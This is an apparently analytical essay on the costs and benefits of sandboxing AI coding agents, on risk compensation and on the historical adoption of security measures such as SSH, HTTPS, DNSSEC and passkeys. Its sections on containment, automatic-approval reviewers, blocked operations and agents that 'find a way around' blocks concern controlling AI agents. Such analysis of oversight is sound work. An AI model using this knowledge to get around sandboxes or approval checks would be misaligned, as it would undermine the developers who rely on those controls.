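| Without the sandbox, the developer | Prompts per day | Time the sandbox saves | Saving after set-up | Break-even blocked operations per day |
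|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers every prompt | 60 | 16.8 minutes | 12.8 minutes | 2.6 |
| Has switched prompts off | 0 | 0 | −4 minutes | None |
| Uses automatic approval | About 7 | 1.9 minutes | −2.1 minutes | None |

A developer who has switched prompts off spends no time on them, so an ordinary sandbox can't save any by removing them. It may still be worthwhile for the developer if it prevents accidents. With one blocked operation a day, the sandbox takes 9 minutes of the developer's time a day, or 9 hours over the 60 days. If an accident would take up 30 hours of the developer's time, the sandbox has to lower its probability over those 60 days by 30 percentage points, a large reduction, to make up for those 9 hours. If the same accident would also take up 300 hours of customers' time, a reduction of 2.7 percentage points is enough to justify the sandbox for the developer and customers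 together.

For this developer, containment can only pay for itself through clean starts, parallel work or rollback. Parallel work is probably the most valuable. Agents that each have their own virtual machine now produce more than 30% of Cursor's merged pull requests, according to Anthropic's *Giving coding agents their own computers* (2026). Any gain to Cursor from this does not depend on prompts.

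Rollback adds little machine time. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes a system that runs each command in a sandbox, with a temporary snapshot around it, before approving it. The sandbox and snapshot add about half a second to an allowed command and 1.5 seconds to a blocked one. An agent that ran 1,000 allowed commands in a day would lose about eight minutes, and the developer would lose less if they were doing something else. Avoiding one tedious repair a day could easily save that much time.

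Vorwerck reported that stretches between interruptions were nine times longer in auto mode. The figure for automatic approval assumes that this means one ninth as many prompts, or about seven a day instead of 60. Even if a sandbox removed 84% of those seven, it would save less than two minutes a day, which is not enough to make up for the set-up time. With no set-up time, the sandbox would break even if it blocked about one operation every three days.

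Automatic approval's mistakes can also be easier to recover from than a sandbox's. Anthropic says that when an action is wrongly blocked, the agent usually needs only one retry to find another way. Some sandbox failures are just as easy to recover from, but others need a person to change the settings.

Codex combines the two approaches. Most actions run in its sandbox without approval, and a separate agent reviews requests to act outside it. OpenAI reports that Codex stops for human approval about 200 times less often in this mode than with manual approval. At that rate, 60 prompts a day would become one every three or four days. The sandbox reduces the number of actions that need review, which saves compute and time. It is unclear how much of the overall gain comes from the sandbox and how much from the reviewer.

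A developer who already uses automatic approval should therefore judge an ordinary sandbox mainly by the harm it prevents. Anthropic describes auto mode as one layer of defence inside a sandbox, not a substitute for the sandbox.

### Scale, shared set-up and unattended work

Running ten agents instead of one would improve the result only modestly, raising the break-even point from 2.6 to 3.3 blocked operations per agent. If each agent produced 60 prompts a day, a sandbox would save 168 minutes instead of 16.8, but the agents would also run into ten times as many blocked operations. Only the set-up time would stay the same. The comparison also assumes that the developer would otherwise answer all 600 prompts, which is unrealistic. Doing so would take more than three hours a day, and most people would switch the prompts off long before that.

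Sharing the set-up helps more, because a team can share repairs as well. If 20 developers use one configuration, the four hours come to 12 seconds per person per day. When one developer finds a missing server and adds it to the shared allowlist, the other 19 never run into the problem, so a five-minute repair averages 15 seconds per developer.

A mistake in a shared configuration also affects everyone who uses it. Garner Health made auto mode the default for all 550 of its employees through a central setting, according to Anthropic. If a company of that size rolled out a sandbox configuration the same way but left out a server, and everyone lost five minutes before somebody fixed it, the company would lose about 46 hours of work. Trying the configuration on a small group first would avoid most of that loss.

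Whether disposable environments save time overall can depend on how many developers use them. Suppose they take 20 hours a month to maintain and save each developer three hours a month otherwise lost to broken environments. A team of seven would save 21 hours, slightly more than the maintenance takes. A developer working alone would lose a net 17 hours a month. Stripe's experience is therefore a poor guide for a company with five engineers.

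Unattended work changes the calculation more than either of these. Answering a prompt takes 20 seconds if the developer is watching, but an agent that asks a question just after everyone has gone home sits idle until morning. Suppose containment makes a developer willing to leave an agent running overnight, and half the time the agent produces a usable change that would have taken the developer two hours. Reviewing each attempt takes 30 minutes. The developer then gains an average of 30 minutes a night, nearly twice what the sandbox saved on prompts in the original example. If only a quarter of the attempts are usable, the gain disappears.

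Containment produces this gain only if the developer wouldn't otherwise leave the agent unattended. The self-driving company Nuro runs research agents overnight in auto mode, and Anthropic says they return finished pull requests by morning. A team like that already has most of the benefit of unattended work, so a sandbox would have to improve the results in some other way. The time lost to blocked operations is also less predictable at night. The agent may find a way around the problem without using any human time, or it may get stuck immediately and waste the whole run.

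### When safer agents get riskier work

These calculations treat R and E as reductions in harm, but containment may also change how much people ask agents to do. Anthropic says a tight perimeter means "you can relax oversight", which is a large part of its appeal. More work with less oversight could cancel out the improvement in safety. Economists and psychologists call this risk compensation. The total depends on three things:

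expected harm = number of actions × failure rate × damage per failure

Containment can make each action safer and still increase total harm if it leads to many more actions. For example, if it cuts the expected harm per action to a tenth but the agent takes twelve times as many actions, total expected harm rises by 20%.

A twelvefold increase is plausible. Anthropic says its own merges per day "grew more than tenfold", which shows how quickly the amount of work can change. But merges are not the same as agent actions, and better models probably explain much of the growth, so the figure doesn't show that containment caused it.

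The failure rate may rise too. *SWE-chat* (2026), a study of real coding-agent sessions, used a security scanner to count the vulnerabilities introduced by new code. It found 0.12 per 1,000 lines in code written by people alone, 0.15 when people and agents both wrote code, and 0.47 in "vibe coding", where users rely fully on the agent. The users and tasks may have differed, so relaxed supervision is only one possible explanation. If the failure rate did triple, a 3.3-fold increase in the number of actions would be enough to cancel out a tenfold reduction in damage per failure.

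The tenfold assumption also does not hold for vulnerabilities, because containment reduces only the damage that stays inside its boundary. A sandbox can stop an agent from deleting files elsewhere on the laptop, but it does nothing about a security flaw in code that the developer later merges. Twelve times as much code with the same rate of flaws would contain twelve times as many flaws.

People may also respond by giving agents more access, which increases the damage each failure can do. In May 2026, Anthropic wrote that a year earlier it would have rejected outright the idea of giving Claude enough access to take down an internal service. That level of access is now routine, and the company says it makes its developers more productive. Anthropic attributes the falling likelihood of failure to better safeguards and model training, and expects the potential damage to grow as capabilities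 and access expand. Its experience is a clear case of safer conditions leading to riskier use, but the company gives no figures to show whether total expected harm rose or fell.

*AI Safety* (2024) takes this worry further by comparing safety measures for increasingly powerful AI to a rock climber's chalk. Chalk improves the climber's grip and allows a higher climb, but if the climber is bound to fall eventually, it does harm, because a fall from higher up is worse. The paper argues that safety measures could likewise postpone the first failure until the system can do more damage. This argument applies only if failure is inevitable and the measure does nothing to limit the damage. A sandbox that holds does limit the damage, so it works more like a rope than like chalk. The chalk comparison fits better if people respond to the sandbox by giving the agent access to production systems.

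### What happened with seat belts and airbags

The best-known evidence on risk compensation comes from driving. Peltzman (1975), in *Regulation of Automobile Safety*, argued that drivers take more risks when safety rules make accidents less harmful to them. He studied the first American car safety rules, from 1966, which required seat belts and other devices. As he recalls in Chicago Booth Review's *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, he found that the rules led to more accidents but made each one less harmful, so the number of drivers killed did not change. He now calls the research "primitive" but still defends the theory, and says the debate is about the size of the effect.

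Some later studies also found a large effect. *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation* found that Formula One drivers became more reckless as their cars became safer. Between 1963 and 1973, the safety changes left the estimated number of driver casualties unchanged on average. However, racing drivers get unusually large rewards for speed, so they may be the people most likely to use up a safety margin.

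Ordinary drivers are a better comparison. Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006), in *An Exploration of the Offset Hypothesis Using Disaggregate Data*, followed 1,307 drivers in Washington State, some of whom switched to cars with airbags or antilock brakes. Safety-conscious drivers were more likely to have these devices, yet the devices had no statistically significant effect on collisions or injuries. They concluded that drivers had probably traded the extra safety for faster trips, but they did not observe anyone's speed. Only 32 of the 646 accidents in their sample involved even a possible injury, so the study could easily have missed a real benefit.

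Studies that use state or national figures mostly suggest the opposite. *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour* (Crandall and Graham, 1984) found some riskier driving, but the direct benefits of the safety devices appeared to "swamp" it. *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior* (Cohen and Einav, 2003) found that seat belts reduced deaths, though by much less than the official estimate, and found no significant sign of risk compensation.

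*Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities* (Anderson, Liang and Sabia, 2022) extended that analysis by 22 years. Laws that let police stop a driver just for not wearing a belt reduced deaths among people in cars by 5% to 9%. If belted drivers had become more reckless, more pedestrians and cyclists should have died, but the main results showed no such increase. A few alternative versions of the analysis did show one, including most of those that gave more weight to larger states.

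The size of the effect is hard to measure because researchers rarely observe the accidents that were prevented. Maheshri and Winston (2026), in *Methodological Shortcomings and Opportunities in Automobile Safety Research*, report that seat belts reduce deaths by 40% to 60% in crash tests and studies of accident reports, but by about 10% in studies of whole states. They attribute the difference to methods that don't account for changes in driving or for careful people being more likely to wear belts. Part of the difference may simply be that a seat belt law changes the habits of only some drivers, so it should reduce deaths by less than a belt does for the person wearing it.

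Public health evidence gives little support to the idea that risk compensation cancels out safety measures. *Is risk compensation threatening public health in the covid-19 pandemic?* (2020) compiled systematic reviews of helmets, HIV prevention and the HPV vaccine, and found no compelling evidence of risk compensation across whole populations. It describes the evidence on driving as still contested, and acknowledges that people may offset part of the benefit under some conditions.

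People seem to offset some of a safety improvement by taking more risk, but usually not all of it. AI agents could be an exception because their use can grow much faster. A driver with an airbag may go a little faster but is very unlikely to drive twelve times as far, whereas a company can increase the number of agents it runs twelvefold within months if the results are good enough.

### The value of the extra work

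Containment can be a good choice even when it leads to more harm, because the extra work it allows has value. Similarly, in the model that Winston and colleagues use for drivers, a driver weighs the value of a faster trip against the expected cost of an accident. Someone who buys an airbag and drives faster may end up no safer, or even less safe, and still be better off by their own standards.

The same reasoning works for agents. Suppose an agent takes 100 actions a day, each saving the developer one minute. One action in 1,000 fails and loses the developer 100 minutes. The work saves 100 minutes a day and the expected harm is 10, for a net gain of 90. Containment then reduces the harm per failure to 10 minutes, and the developer responds by having the agent take 1,200 actions a day. The expected harm rises to 12 minutes, but the work now saves 1,200, for a net gain of 1,188.

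The extra actions would probably be worth less than the original 100, since people tend to give agents the most useful tasks first. But the extra work only has to be worth more than the two extra minutes of harm plus the cost of containment and review. A developer who bears all of the harm and judges it correctly has no reason to expand the work beyond the point where it stops being worthwhile.

Both conditions can fail. Developers who approve prompts by reflex may also misjudge how much risk they are adding, and the harm often falls on somebody else. If customers bear all of it in this example, their expected loss rises from 10 minutes to 12 while the developer gets the benefit. The developer could compensate them and still have a large net gain, but that gain doesn't guarantee compensation. Without compensation or a share in the benefits, customers are better off only if the expected damage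 per action falls faster than the number of actions grows.

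## Why bundled security may spread faster: a model and the record of internet protocols

Internet security offers decades of evidence on whether safety features spread faster when they also save people time. Some secure protocols (rules that computers follow to communicate) have spread to nearly everyone, while others have been slow to gain users for 20 years.

Secure protocols often face an extra obstacle. Both ends of a connection need to support them, so the first person to install one may have nobody to use it with.

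### The cost of going first

Ozment and Schechter (2006), in *Bootstrapping the Adoption of Internet Security Protocols*, turn this obstacle into a simple model. A user adopts a security technology when its benefit exceeds its cost, and the benefit grows with x, the share of users who have already adopted it:

B(x) = ln(1 + Qx), where Q = e^M − 1

M is the benefit each user gets once everyone has adopted. The logarithm means that each new adopter adds less than the one before.

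Suppose M is 2 days of work and adoption takes each user 1 day. Everyone would gain a day if everyone adopted, but the first user spends a day and gets almost nothing back. Users break even when the share of adopters is x = (e − 1) ÷ (e² − 1), or about 27%. Adoption stalls below that share because anyone who joins loses time. Above it, each new user gains time and makes the technology more attractive to the rest.

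Now suppose the technology comes with a complement, a feature that users want for its own sake, with a net benefit of 0.6 days per user. The security benefit then only has to cover the remaining 0.4 days, which it does once about 8% of users have adopted the technology. If the complement's net benefit is at least 1 day, even the first user has no reason to wait.

| Share who have adopted | Security benefit | Net gain, security alone | Net gain with the complement |
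|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | −1.00 | −0.40 |
| 5% | 0.28 | −0.72 | −0.12 |
| 10% | 0.49 | −0.51 | 0.09 |
| 27% | 1.00 | 0 | 0.60 |
| 50% | 1.43 | 0.43 | 1.03 |
| 100% | 2.00 | 1.00 | 1.60 |

The exact percentages depend on the assumed curve. If the benefit grew in proportion to the number of adopters, the threshold would be 50% without the complement and 20% with it. The model also assumes that users are all alike and consider only how many others have adopted so far. In an older model by Farrell and Saloner, identical firms that know one another's interests always switch to a better standard because each can predict that the others will, but real users rarely know that much about one another.

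Early adoption is even harder for protocols that prove who sent a message. Ozment and Schechter give the example of Bob, who receives an unsigned email that appears to come from Alice. Bob should reject it as a forgery if Alice signs all her email, but it may well be genuine if she has never adopted signatures. He usually has no secure way to find out whether she has. He can accept unsigned email and lose most of the protection, or reject it and lose contact with everyone who hasn't adopted signatures. Rejecting it only makes sense once most of the people he hears from sign their messages.

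### Mandates, subsidies and agreements

Bundling is one of several ways to get past the threshold. Ozment and Schechter also consider compulsion, payment and agreements to adopt together. In the example, these would have to achieve the following:

| Approach | What it has to achieve | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Bundling | Give each user something worth 1, or 0.6 once 8% have adopted | Users must want the extra feature |
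| Subsidy | Lower each user's cost by the same amounts | Somebody has to pay |
| Mandate for everyone | Penalise refusal by at least 1 | No government has authority over the whole internet |
| Mandate for some | Compel 27% of users to adopt | These users bear the losses of going first |
| Coordination | Get 27% of users to adopt together | Partners have to find one another and keep their word |

A subsidy has the same effect on the threshold as a complement of equal value, and it can be small compared with the eventual gains. Suppose a million users join one after another, and each receives just enough to break even on joining. The payments stop once 27% have joined and total about 112,000 days of work, while full adoption brings a net gain of a million days. The people who gain could in principle fund the subsidy themselves, but Ozment and Schechter point out that such gains are often spread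 over too many people to collect.

An organisation can also get past the threshold alone if most of its communication is internal. Companies first bought fax machines to connect their own offices, and the machines then became more useful to everyone else.

The economists Richard Cornes and Todd Sandler studied a related case, goods that benefit both the buyer and the public. People who ignore the public benefit may still buy such a good for the private one, which gives the public some protection. Matthew Kotchen applied the idea to environmentally friendly products and showed that they can backfire, because buyers may cut back on other contributions, such as donations. Similarly, a company that adopts a sandbox to save time could spend less on its other defences.

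In the adoption model, more adopters always make a technology at least as attractive to the next user. In this theory, more adopters can make it less attractive when the benefit is public, because people already protected by others' efforts have less reason to contribute.

### SSH and secure file transfer

SSH is a program for logging in to a distant computer over an encrypted connection. Tatu Ylönen released it in July 1995, after an attacker had intercepted passwords on his university's network. It had about 20,000 users by the end of that year and an estimated two million by the end of 2000. It largely replaced telnet, an older program that sent passwords in plain text.

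Secure file transfer did much less well at first, even though the old protocol, FTP, also exposed passwords. Rosasco and Larochelle (2003), in *How and Why More Secure Technologies Succeed in Legacy Markets*, attribute the difference mainly to SSH doing everything the older tools did and being easier to use.

SSH also made it easier to run a program on a distant computer while its window appears on the user's own screen, which many Unix systems allow. With the older tools, users had to adjust their settings for this in every session, but SSH did it automatically. The secure alternatives to FTP offered no comparable new function, and encryption slowed transfers.

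Network effects hardly held SSH back. Most people logged in to only a few computers, often belonging to their own employer or university, so the total number of SSH servers didn't matter to them. An administrator could install SSH on those computers, tell everyone to switch and get nearly all the benefit at once. SSH also avoided most of Bob's problem with unsigned email. It keeps a record of which servers have identified themselves before, so it can protect later connections as long as nobody interfered with the first.

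Rosasco and Larochelle name several other differences that could explain the result:

- SSH had an open standard, and developers had written more than a dozen compatible programs for it. Secure file transfer had several competing methods that often didn't work together.
- Free versions of SSH were widely available, while buyers of secure file transfer had to choose among confusing commercial and free options.
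- A stolen telnet password could help an attacker take over a whole computer. A stolen FTP password often harmed only one user.

The last difference is a safety reason for choosing SSH, because the administrators who chose it also had to repair the damage after a break-in. Its success therefore can't be credited to convenience alone. With only two cases and this many differences between them, the comparison can't show how much the automatic display of remote programs contributed.

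The same history suggests that a secure tool may not need a new function to spread. SSH came with scp, a secure replacement for an older copying command, rcp. It kept the familiar interface and largely replaced rcp. But scp lacked some of FTP's power and ease of use, and FTP survived. People seem willing to accept a secure tool that merely matches the old one if switching is easy, especially if it comes with something they already want.

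### How HTTPS became normal

HTTPS encrypts the connection between a browser and a website and checks that the site is the one the user asked for. To use it, a site needs a certificate from an organisation that browsers trust. In 2006, according to Ozment and Schechter, there were fewer than 300,000 such certificates, compared with 40 million registered names ending in .com alone. Visa and Mastercard had required online merchants to use HTTPS. This partial mandate led merchants and banks to adopt it, but most other sites didn't follow.

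HTTPS has since become almost universal, though the figure depends on the measure. TechnologyChecker's *HTTPS Usage Statistics Q3 2026* (2026) reports that in the third quarter of 2026, 98.9% of requests from people and 88.3% of automated requests on Cloudflare's large network used HTTPS. W3Techs (2025) found that 87.6% of websites used it by default. Willison notes that Firefox's data gives a lower share of traffic, about 80% in late 2025.

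In Chrome, the share of page visits using HTTPS rose from 30–45% in 2015 to 95–99% around 2020 and then levelled off, according to *HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025). The main cause was probably that certificates became cheaper and easier to obtain and maintain. *Let's Encrypt* (Aas, Barnes and colleagues, 2019) reports that the five largest sellers charged an average of $178 for a basic one-year certificate in 2015. Administrators often needed more than an hour to install one, and had to repeat the work when it expired. Let's Encrypt, a non-profit certificate authority that opened to the public in December 2015, made certificates free and let software obtain and renew them automatically.

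In the model, a cost of 0.1 instead of 1 lowers the threshold from 27% to under 2%. HTTPS also faced a lower threshold by then because browsers already supported it. A site that installed a Let's Encrypt certificate could use it with nearly every visitor immediately. Aas and colleagues contrast this with DANE, a rival method of authenticating websites, which relied on changes to both browsers and servers. Engineers published DANE three years before Let's Encrypt opened, but by 2019 almost no web servers used it and no major browser supported it.

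Aas and colleagues built Let's Encrypt, so they have an interest in crediting it, but their data does show a large change. Among about 141,000 sites that stayed in the million most popular, the number without encryption fell from about 62,000 in 2015 to 20,000 in January 2019, when about 30,000 used Let's Encrypt. Some of Let's Encrypt's growth came from sites that already had certificates from other providers, so not all 30,000 were new adopters of encryption.

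Many site owners never made the decision themselves, because hosting companies such as Squarespace and Wix obtained certificates for all their customers. This would have been much harder if the companies had needed to pay for each certificate. The largest of these hosting companies accounted for about a third of the names with Let's Encrypt certificates.

Browser makers also gave site owners reasons to switch to HTTPS that had little to do with the owners' own security. Chrome and other browsers began labelling unencrypted pages as insecure, which could put off visitors. Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, announced in *Secure Contexts Everywhere* (2018) that new web features would work only on secure pages. This is a strong form of bundling, because site owners have to use HTTPS to get the new features. Mozilla allowed exceptions where other browsers already offered a feature on insecure pages.

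It is hard to say how much either kind of pressure contributed, because both overlapped with the fall in cost. TechnologyChecker attributes the lower share of HTTPS among automated requests to the absence of warnings, since a script has no address bar. But many of those scripts are also old and may no longer be maintained.

The strongest browser warning came too late to explain the growth. In October 2026, Chrome began asking all users for permission before connecting to a public site without encryption (DeBlasio, Trouton and colleagues, 2026, *Chrome Now Warns Before Insecure HTTP Connections*). Google could do this without annoying people because few unencrypted sites were left. In an earlier trial, the median user saw less than one warning a week.

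Private addresses, such as the settings page of a home router, provide further evidence that people use security less when it is harder to set up. Getting a certificate for one is still complicated, because the same address can belong to different devices on different networks. Thompson and colleagues found that 84% of page visits in Chrome on Linux used HTTPS, or nearly 97% excluding private addresses. But attacks on private addresses are also harder to carry out, so some owners may see less need for protection.

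### IPsec, the bundle that did not help much

IPsec can encrypt and authenticate almost any internet traffic, not just web pages. Bundling it with IPv6, the newer version of the basic protocol that carries data across the internet, was a promising way to spread it. IPv6 offers vastly more addresses, and its specifications required devices to support IPsec, so anyone who moved to IPv6 for the addresses would get the security software too.

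The plan got the software onto devices but didn't get people to use it. Two computers still had to establish each other's identity and agree on keys, and Ozment and Schechter identify key management as a major barrier. Companies could overcome it in virtual private networks, which connect staff to their employer's systems, by giving staff software with the right keys already in it. This use didn't benefit people outside the company, so it did little to spread IPsec elsewhere.

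In 2011, the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets internet standards, downgraded IPsec from a requirement to a recommendation for IPv6 devices. IPsec remains common in private networks, but most ordinary IPv6 connections don't use it.

The IPv6 bundle was weak because users got the additional addresses whether or not they turned on IPsec. In the model, a complement counts towards adoption only if people lose it by refusing the security feature. Mozilla's rule for new web features did meet that condition.

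### DNSSEC after 20 years

The domain name system (DNS) translates a name such as example.com into the numerical address of a computer. DNSSEC adds signatures to DNS answers so that users' software can detect forgeries. The owner of a name has to sign its records, and someone on the user's side, usually the internet provider or another company that looks up addresses, has to check the signatures. Neither side gains much unless the other does its part.

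Ozment and Schechter expected a combination of subsidies, partial mandates and bundled features to be enough for widespread adoption, though they didn't predict how long it would take. Almost 20 years later, DNSSEC adoption is still low. APNIC's *Towards an industry best practice for DNSSEC automation* (2026) puts validation at 36% and secure delegation at 7% in 2025. According to CircleID, validation is the share of users' lookups that go through a service that checks signatures, and secure delegation is the share of domain names whose owners have set up signing. An internet provider can turn on checking for all its customers, so the 7% is a better measure of whether people choose DNSSEC themselves.

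Bundling failed partly because people could get the complements without DNSSEC. One proposed complement was a directory record indicating to browsers that a site always uses HTTPS, which would be trustworthy only if DNSSEC protected it. Browsers now have their own list of such sites, so site owners don't need DNSSEC for this. Two others, SPF and DKIM, help detect forged email even when the directory is unsigned. DANE could have saved site owners the price of a certificate, but Let's Encrypt made certificates free for everybody.

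Small payments worked much better in some countries. *DNSSEC Operational Practices* (van Rijswijk-Deij, 2018) reports that 58% of Norwegian domain names, 54% of Swedish and 53% of Dutch were signed, compared with 2% in Denmark, 1% in Finland and 0.7% for .com. It attributes the high figures to incentives. This is fairly convincing, because neighbouring countries are unlikely to differ that much in their need for security.

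SIDN's *DNSSEC adoption heavily dependent on incentives and active promotion* describes one such scheme. The registry, which manages the names under a national ending, gave the companies that sell those names 10% off the annual fee for each name they kept signed. It also paid for training and added DNSSEC to the free software it gave them. A 10% discount would matter little to someone with a single name, but a seller that manages 100,000 names can sign them all with the same system.

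The Dutch experience also casts doubt on the idea that adoption takes off once it passes a threshold. In 2018, when about half of Dutch domain names were signed, only one in five Dutch internet access providers supported DNSSEC, according to APNIC's *Bang for buck* (2018). Most public bodies had signed their names, but banks had almost completely ignored DNSSEC. Banks have a lot to lose from forged addresses, so needing security was apparently not enough to make them adopt it.

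DNSSEC also carries a risk that the discount does little to reduce. A mistake with the keys can make a website unreachable for everyone whose provider checks signatures, and the problem can last until stored copies of the bad record expire. A cautious owner may therefore see signing as riskier than not signing. Several national registries now automate the work, much as Let's Encrypt did for certificates. For .com, which accounts for 42% of all domain names, automation needs approval from ICANN, the organisation that coordinates the domain name system. Only 4.3% of .com names were signed in 2023, according to CircleID (2023).

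### Containment is closer to SSH than to DNSSEC

A sandbox can save a developer from answering prompts even if nobody else uses one. Stripe's devboxes were useful to its engineers regardless of what other payment companies did. As with SSH, the organisation that uses containment gets most of the benefit, so containment should be worthwhile even when few others have adopted it. An administrator can also set it up for everyone who would benefit.

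Weak network effects have a disadvantage too. If 30% of companies contain their agents, that gives the other 70% little extra reason to do the same. Each company decides mainly on its own costs and gains, so a measure that pays for itself only at companies of Stripe's size might never spread beyond them.

Some of the problems with sandboxes may ease as more people adopt them. Rosasco and Larochelle note that SSH became more valuable as more people learned to use it. Similarly, if most people who use the test runner Jest ran it in sandboxes, its developers would have a strong reason to fix the failures that can occur there. The benefit would be greatest if different sandboxes behaved alike, but the coding tools currently have different settings and defaults. Secure file transfer had a similar problem with incompatible versions.

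The history of SSH also suggests that a sandbox will spread more easily if developers can keep using the same commands. They have little to change if the sandbox runs "npm test" exactly as before, but one that breaks Docker forces them to choose between containment and a tool they need. Early users of secure file transfer faced a similar choice, because they had to give up some of what FTP could do.

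The failures of IPsec and DNSSEC point to a more serious problem for containment. A productivity gain encourages people to adopt a safety feature only if they can't easily get that gain without it. Claude Code's auto mode, for example, removes most permission prompts without a sandbox. Clean starts and separate machines for parallel agents are harder to get without some form of isolation, so they are probably the better features to bundle with containment.

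## Passkeys, memory-safe languages and application sandboxes

People who log in to websites or write software have also had to choose between features that only make them safer and features that save effort too. Their choices are a useful check on the evidence from the history of internet protocols because network effects influence them less. A passkey, which replaces a password, needs only the website's support, and a program that limits its own access protects its user even if no other program does.

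### Two-factor login, optional and automatic

Two-factor login adds a second proof of identity to the password, such as a code from a text message, so someone who steals only the password can't get into the account. The user gets no other benefit, so this is a pure-safety feature, and it makes daily logins slightly slower. *Get a Free Item Pack with Every Activation!* (2019), a study of whether rewards persuade people to use two-factor login, cites a telephone banking experiment by Gunson and colleagues in which participants who had to enter a code from a small device as well as a PIN considered this more secure but less convenient.

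Few people turned on two-factor login while it was optional. A Google engineer said in January 2018 that fewer than 10% of active Google accounts used it. Twitter, now X, reported that 2.3% of its active accounts had it turned on in the second half of 2020. Both companies offered it for free, so price can't explain the low figures.

By 2018, when about 1.5 billion people used Gmail, some seven years of optional two-factor login had probably reached at most 150 million accounts. In 2021 alone, Google automatically enrolled over 150 million people in two-step verification, by its own count. It also made the feature mandatory for more than 2 million YouTube accounts that year, according to TechTarget.

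Google reported a 50% fall in compromised accounts as a result, but press reports differ on what it compared. TechTarget quotes the company describing a decrease among enrolled users, while 9to5Google quotes it comparing them with users who were not enrolled. If Google compared the two groups, its choice of accounts could explain some of the difference. For example, people who had already added a recovery phone number may have been both easier to enrol and more careful than average.

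The low uptake before 2021 probably didn't mean that people strongly disliked two-factor login. *Get a Free Item Pack with Every Activation!* also describes surveys by Colnago and colleagues before and after one two-factor system became compulsory, in which most users found it a bit annoying but easy to use. Many people may never have got round to changing a setting whose benefit they couldn't see. Google deals with stolen accounts every day, so it had more reason to act than most of its users.

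### Passkeys

A passkey lets the user log in without a password or a code:

1. When the user creates a passkey, their device generates two matching keys. It keeps the private key and gives the public key to the website.
2. At each login, the website sends the device a random number.
3. The user unlocks the passkey with a fingerprint, face scan or PIN, and the device signs the number with the private key.
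4. The website uses the public key to check the signature.

A device uses a passkey only on the website it belongs to, so a fake login page gets nothing a thief could use. The user also has nothing to remember or type, which makes passkeys a bundled safety feature.

Passkeys can make logging in much faster. For its *Passkey Index* (2025), the FIDO Alliance, the industry body behind the passkey standard, surveyed nine of its members, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and PayPal. Logging in took 8.5 seconds on average with a passkey and 31.2 seconds with other methods. Passkey logins succeeded 93% of the time, compared with 63% for the others. If people retry until they succeed, and a failed attempt takes as long as a successful one, a login takes about 9 seconds with a passkey and 50 seconds without. Someone who logs in three times a day would then save about two minutes a day.

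Uptake of passkeys is much higher than it was for optional two-factor login. At the nine companies, 93% of accounts could use passkeys, 36% had one, and passkeys accounted for 26% of all logins. If people with passkeys log in about as often as everyone else, they use passkeys for roughly 70% of their logins. People seem to keep using passkeys once they have them, so the larger obstacle is getting people to create one.

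Comparing passkeys with two-factor login shows the effect of convenience only roughly, because much else differed too. The nine companies belong to the body that promotes passkeys and took part voluntarily, and a company with disappointing results had less reason to share them. Google, Amazon and PayPal accounts are also worth more to a thief than most Twitter accounts, so their owners may be more willing to protect them.

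The speed comparison depends on the baseline, as it does for sandboxes. The FIDO Alliance says the slower methods include email verification, text-message codes and logging in through another service. A browser that fills in a saved password can log somebody in within a few seconds. Someone who uses saved passwords without a second factor may therefore gain almost no time from a passkey, even though their account probably needs the protection most. People who have passkeys may also have newer phones and more practice with technology, which would raise their success rate with any login method.

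More recent figures depend heavily on what they count. FIDO Alliance's *The State of Passkeys 2026* (2026) surveyed 11,000 consumers in ten countries, and 75% said they had enabled a passkey on at least some accounts. That share includes people with one passkey and dozens of accounts without one. About half said they used passkeys whenever possible or most of the time.

Login records show less use than that. *Passkey Authentications Double but Adoption Still Slow* (Muncaster, 2026) reports data from the password manager Dashlane for the year to June 2026. Passkey logins nearly doubled to 2.5 million a month, but they made up only 28% of Dashlane users' logins at Google, 18% at PayPal, 17% at Amazon and 8% at eBay. Dashlane's customers may care more about security than most people, but passkeys also add less convenience for them because Dashlane already fills in their passwords.

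Lack of information doesn't seem to be the main problem. In a survey for the security companies Yubico and Okta, 87% of security professionals knew about passkeys, but 43% still logged in to work with a password (Pogorelec, 2026, *The people who know passkeys best are still typing passwords*).

Many of those professionals probably can't choose how they log in, because their employer decides. The FIDO Alliance also surveyed 1,400 decision-makers at organisations with at least 500 employees. Although 68% of the organisations had deployed passkeys or were testing or rolling them out, 57% said their employees still mostly logged in with methods that a fake website can defeat. The most common obstacles were old internal systems that didn't work with passkeys (38%), getting the money approved (35%) and worries about restoring access after an employee loses a device (33%). Saving each employee a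 few seconds does little to solve any of these problems.

Employers cited security and convenience at similar rates as reasons for using passkeys. When the FIDO Alliance asked for their three main reasons, 39% chose better protection against phishing and similar attacks, 34% chose faster logins and a better experience for employees, 31% chose legal or regulatory requirements, and 25% chose the cost of resetting passwords. These answers don't show how many would have adopted passkeys for security alone.

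Some companies have concluded that convenience won't be enough to get people to switch to passkeys. LY Corporation, which took part in the *Passkey Index*, will make them compulsory for Yahoo Japan users in spring 2027. Dashlane's chief product officer, Christophe Frenet, told Muncaster that more companies need to "go from soft adoption to enforcing the change". Dashlane sells software that stores passkeys, so it would benefit from such rules, though it would presumably rather report that people were switching without them.

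### Sandboxes that programs build for themselves

Developers can build a sandbox into their own programs. A document viewer, for example, can open the file that the user selected and then permanently give up the ability to open any others. An attacker who takes over the viewer through a malicious document can then do very little. Most of the benefit goes to the program's users rather than to the developer who does the work.

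Alhindi and Hallett (2024), in *Sandboxing Adoption in Open Source Ecosystems*, measured how often developers use sandboxes. Between April and August 2023, they downloaded the source code of more than 160,000 packages, the units in which an operating system distributes software, from four open-source systems. They searched the code for commands that start a sandbox, excluded matches that appeared only in comments or tests, and reviewed the remaining packages by hand. They also counted packages that depend on a sandboxed package, and checked which processes ran in a sandbox just after each system started.

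| System | Packages that sandbox themselves | Packages that depend on a sandboxed package | Sandboxed processes after start-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debian | 0.68% | 17% | 5 of 120 |
| Fedora | 0.62% | 37% | 16 of 137 |
| OpenBSD | 1.48% | 25% | 33 of 36 |
| FreeBSD | 0.14% | 45% | 3 of 47 |

About 0.6% of packages across all four systems used a sandbox directly. Landlock, which Codex now uses to control file access, appeared only in tests and a sample program.

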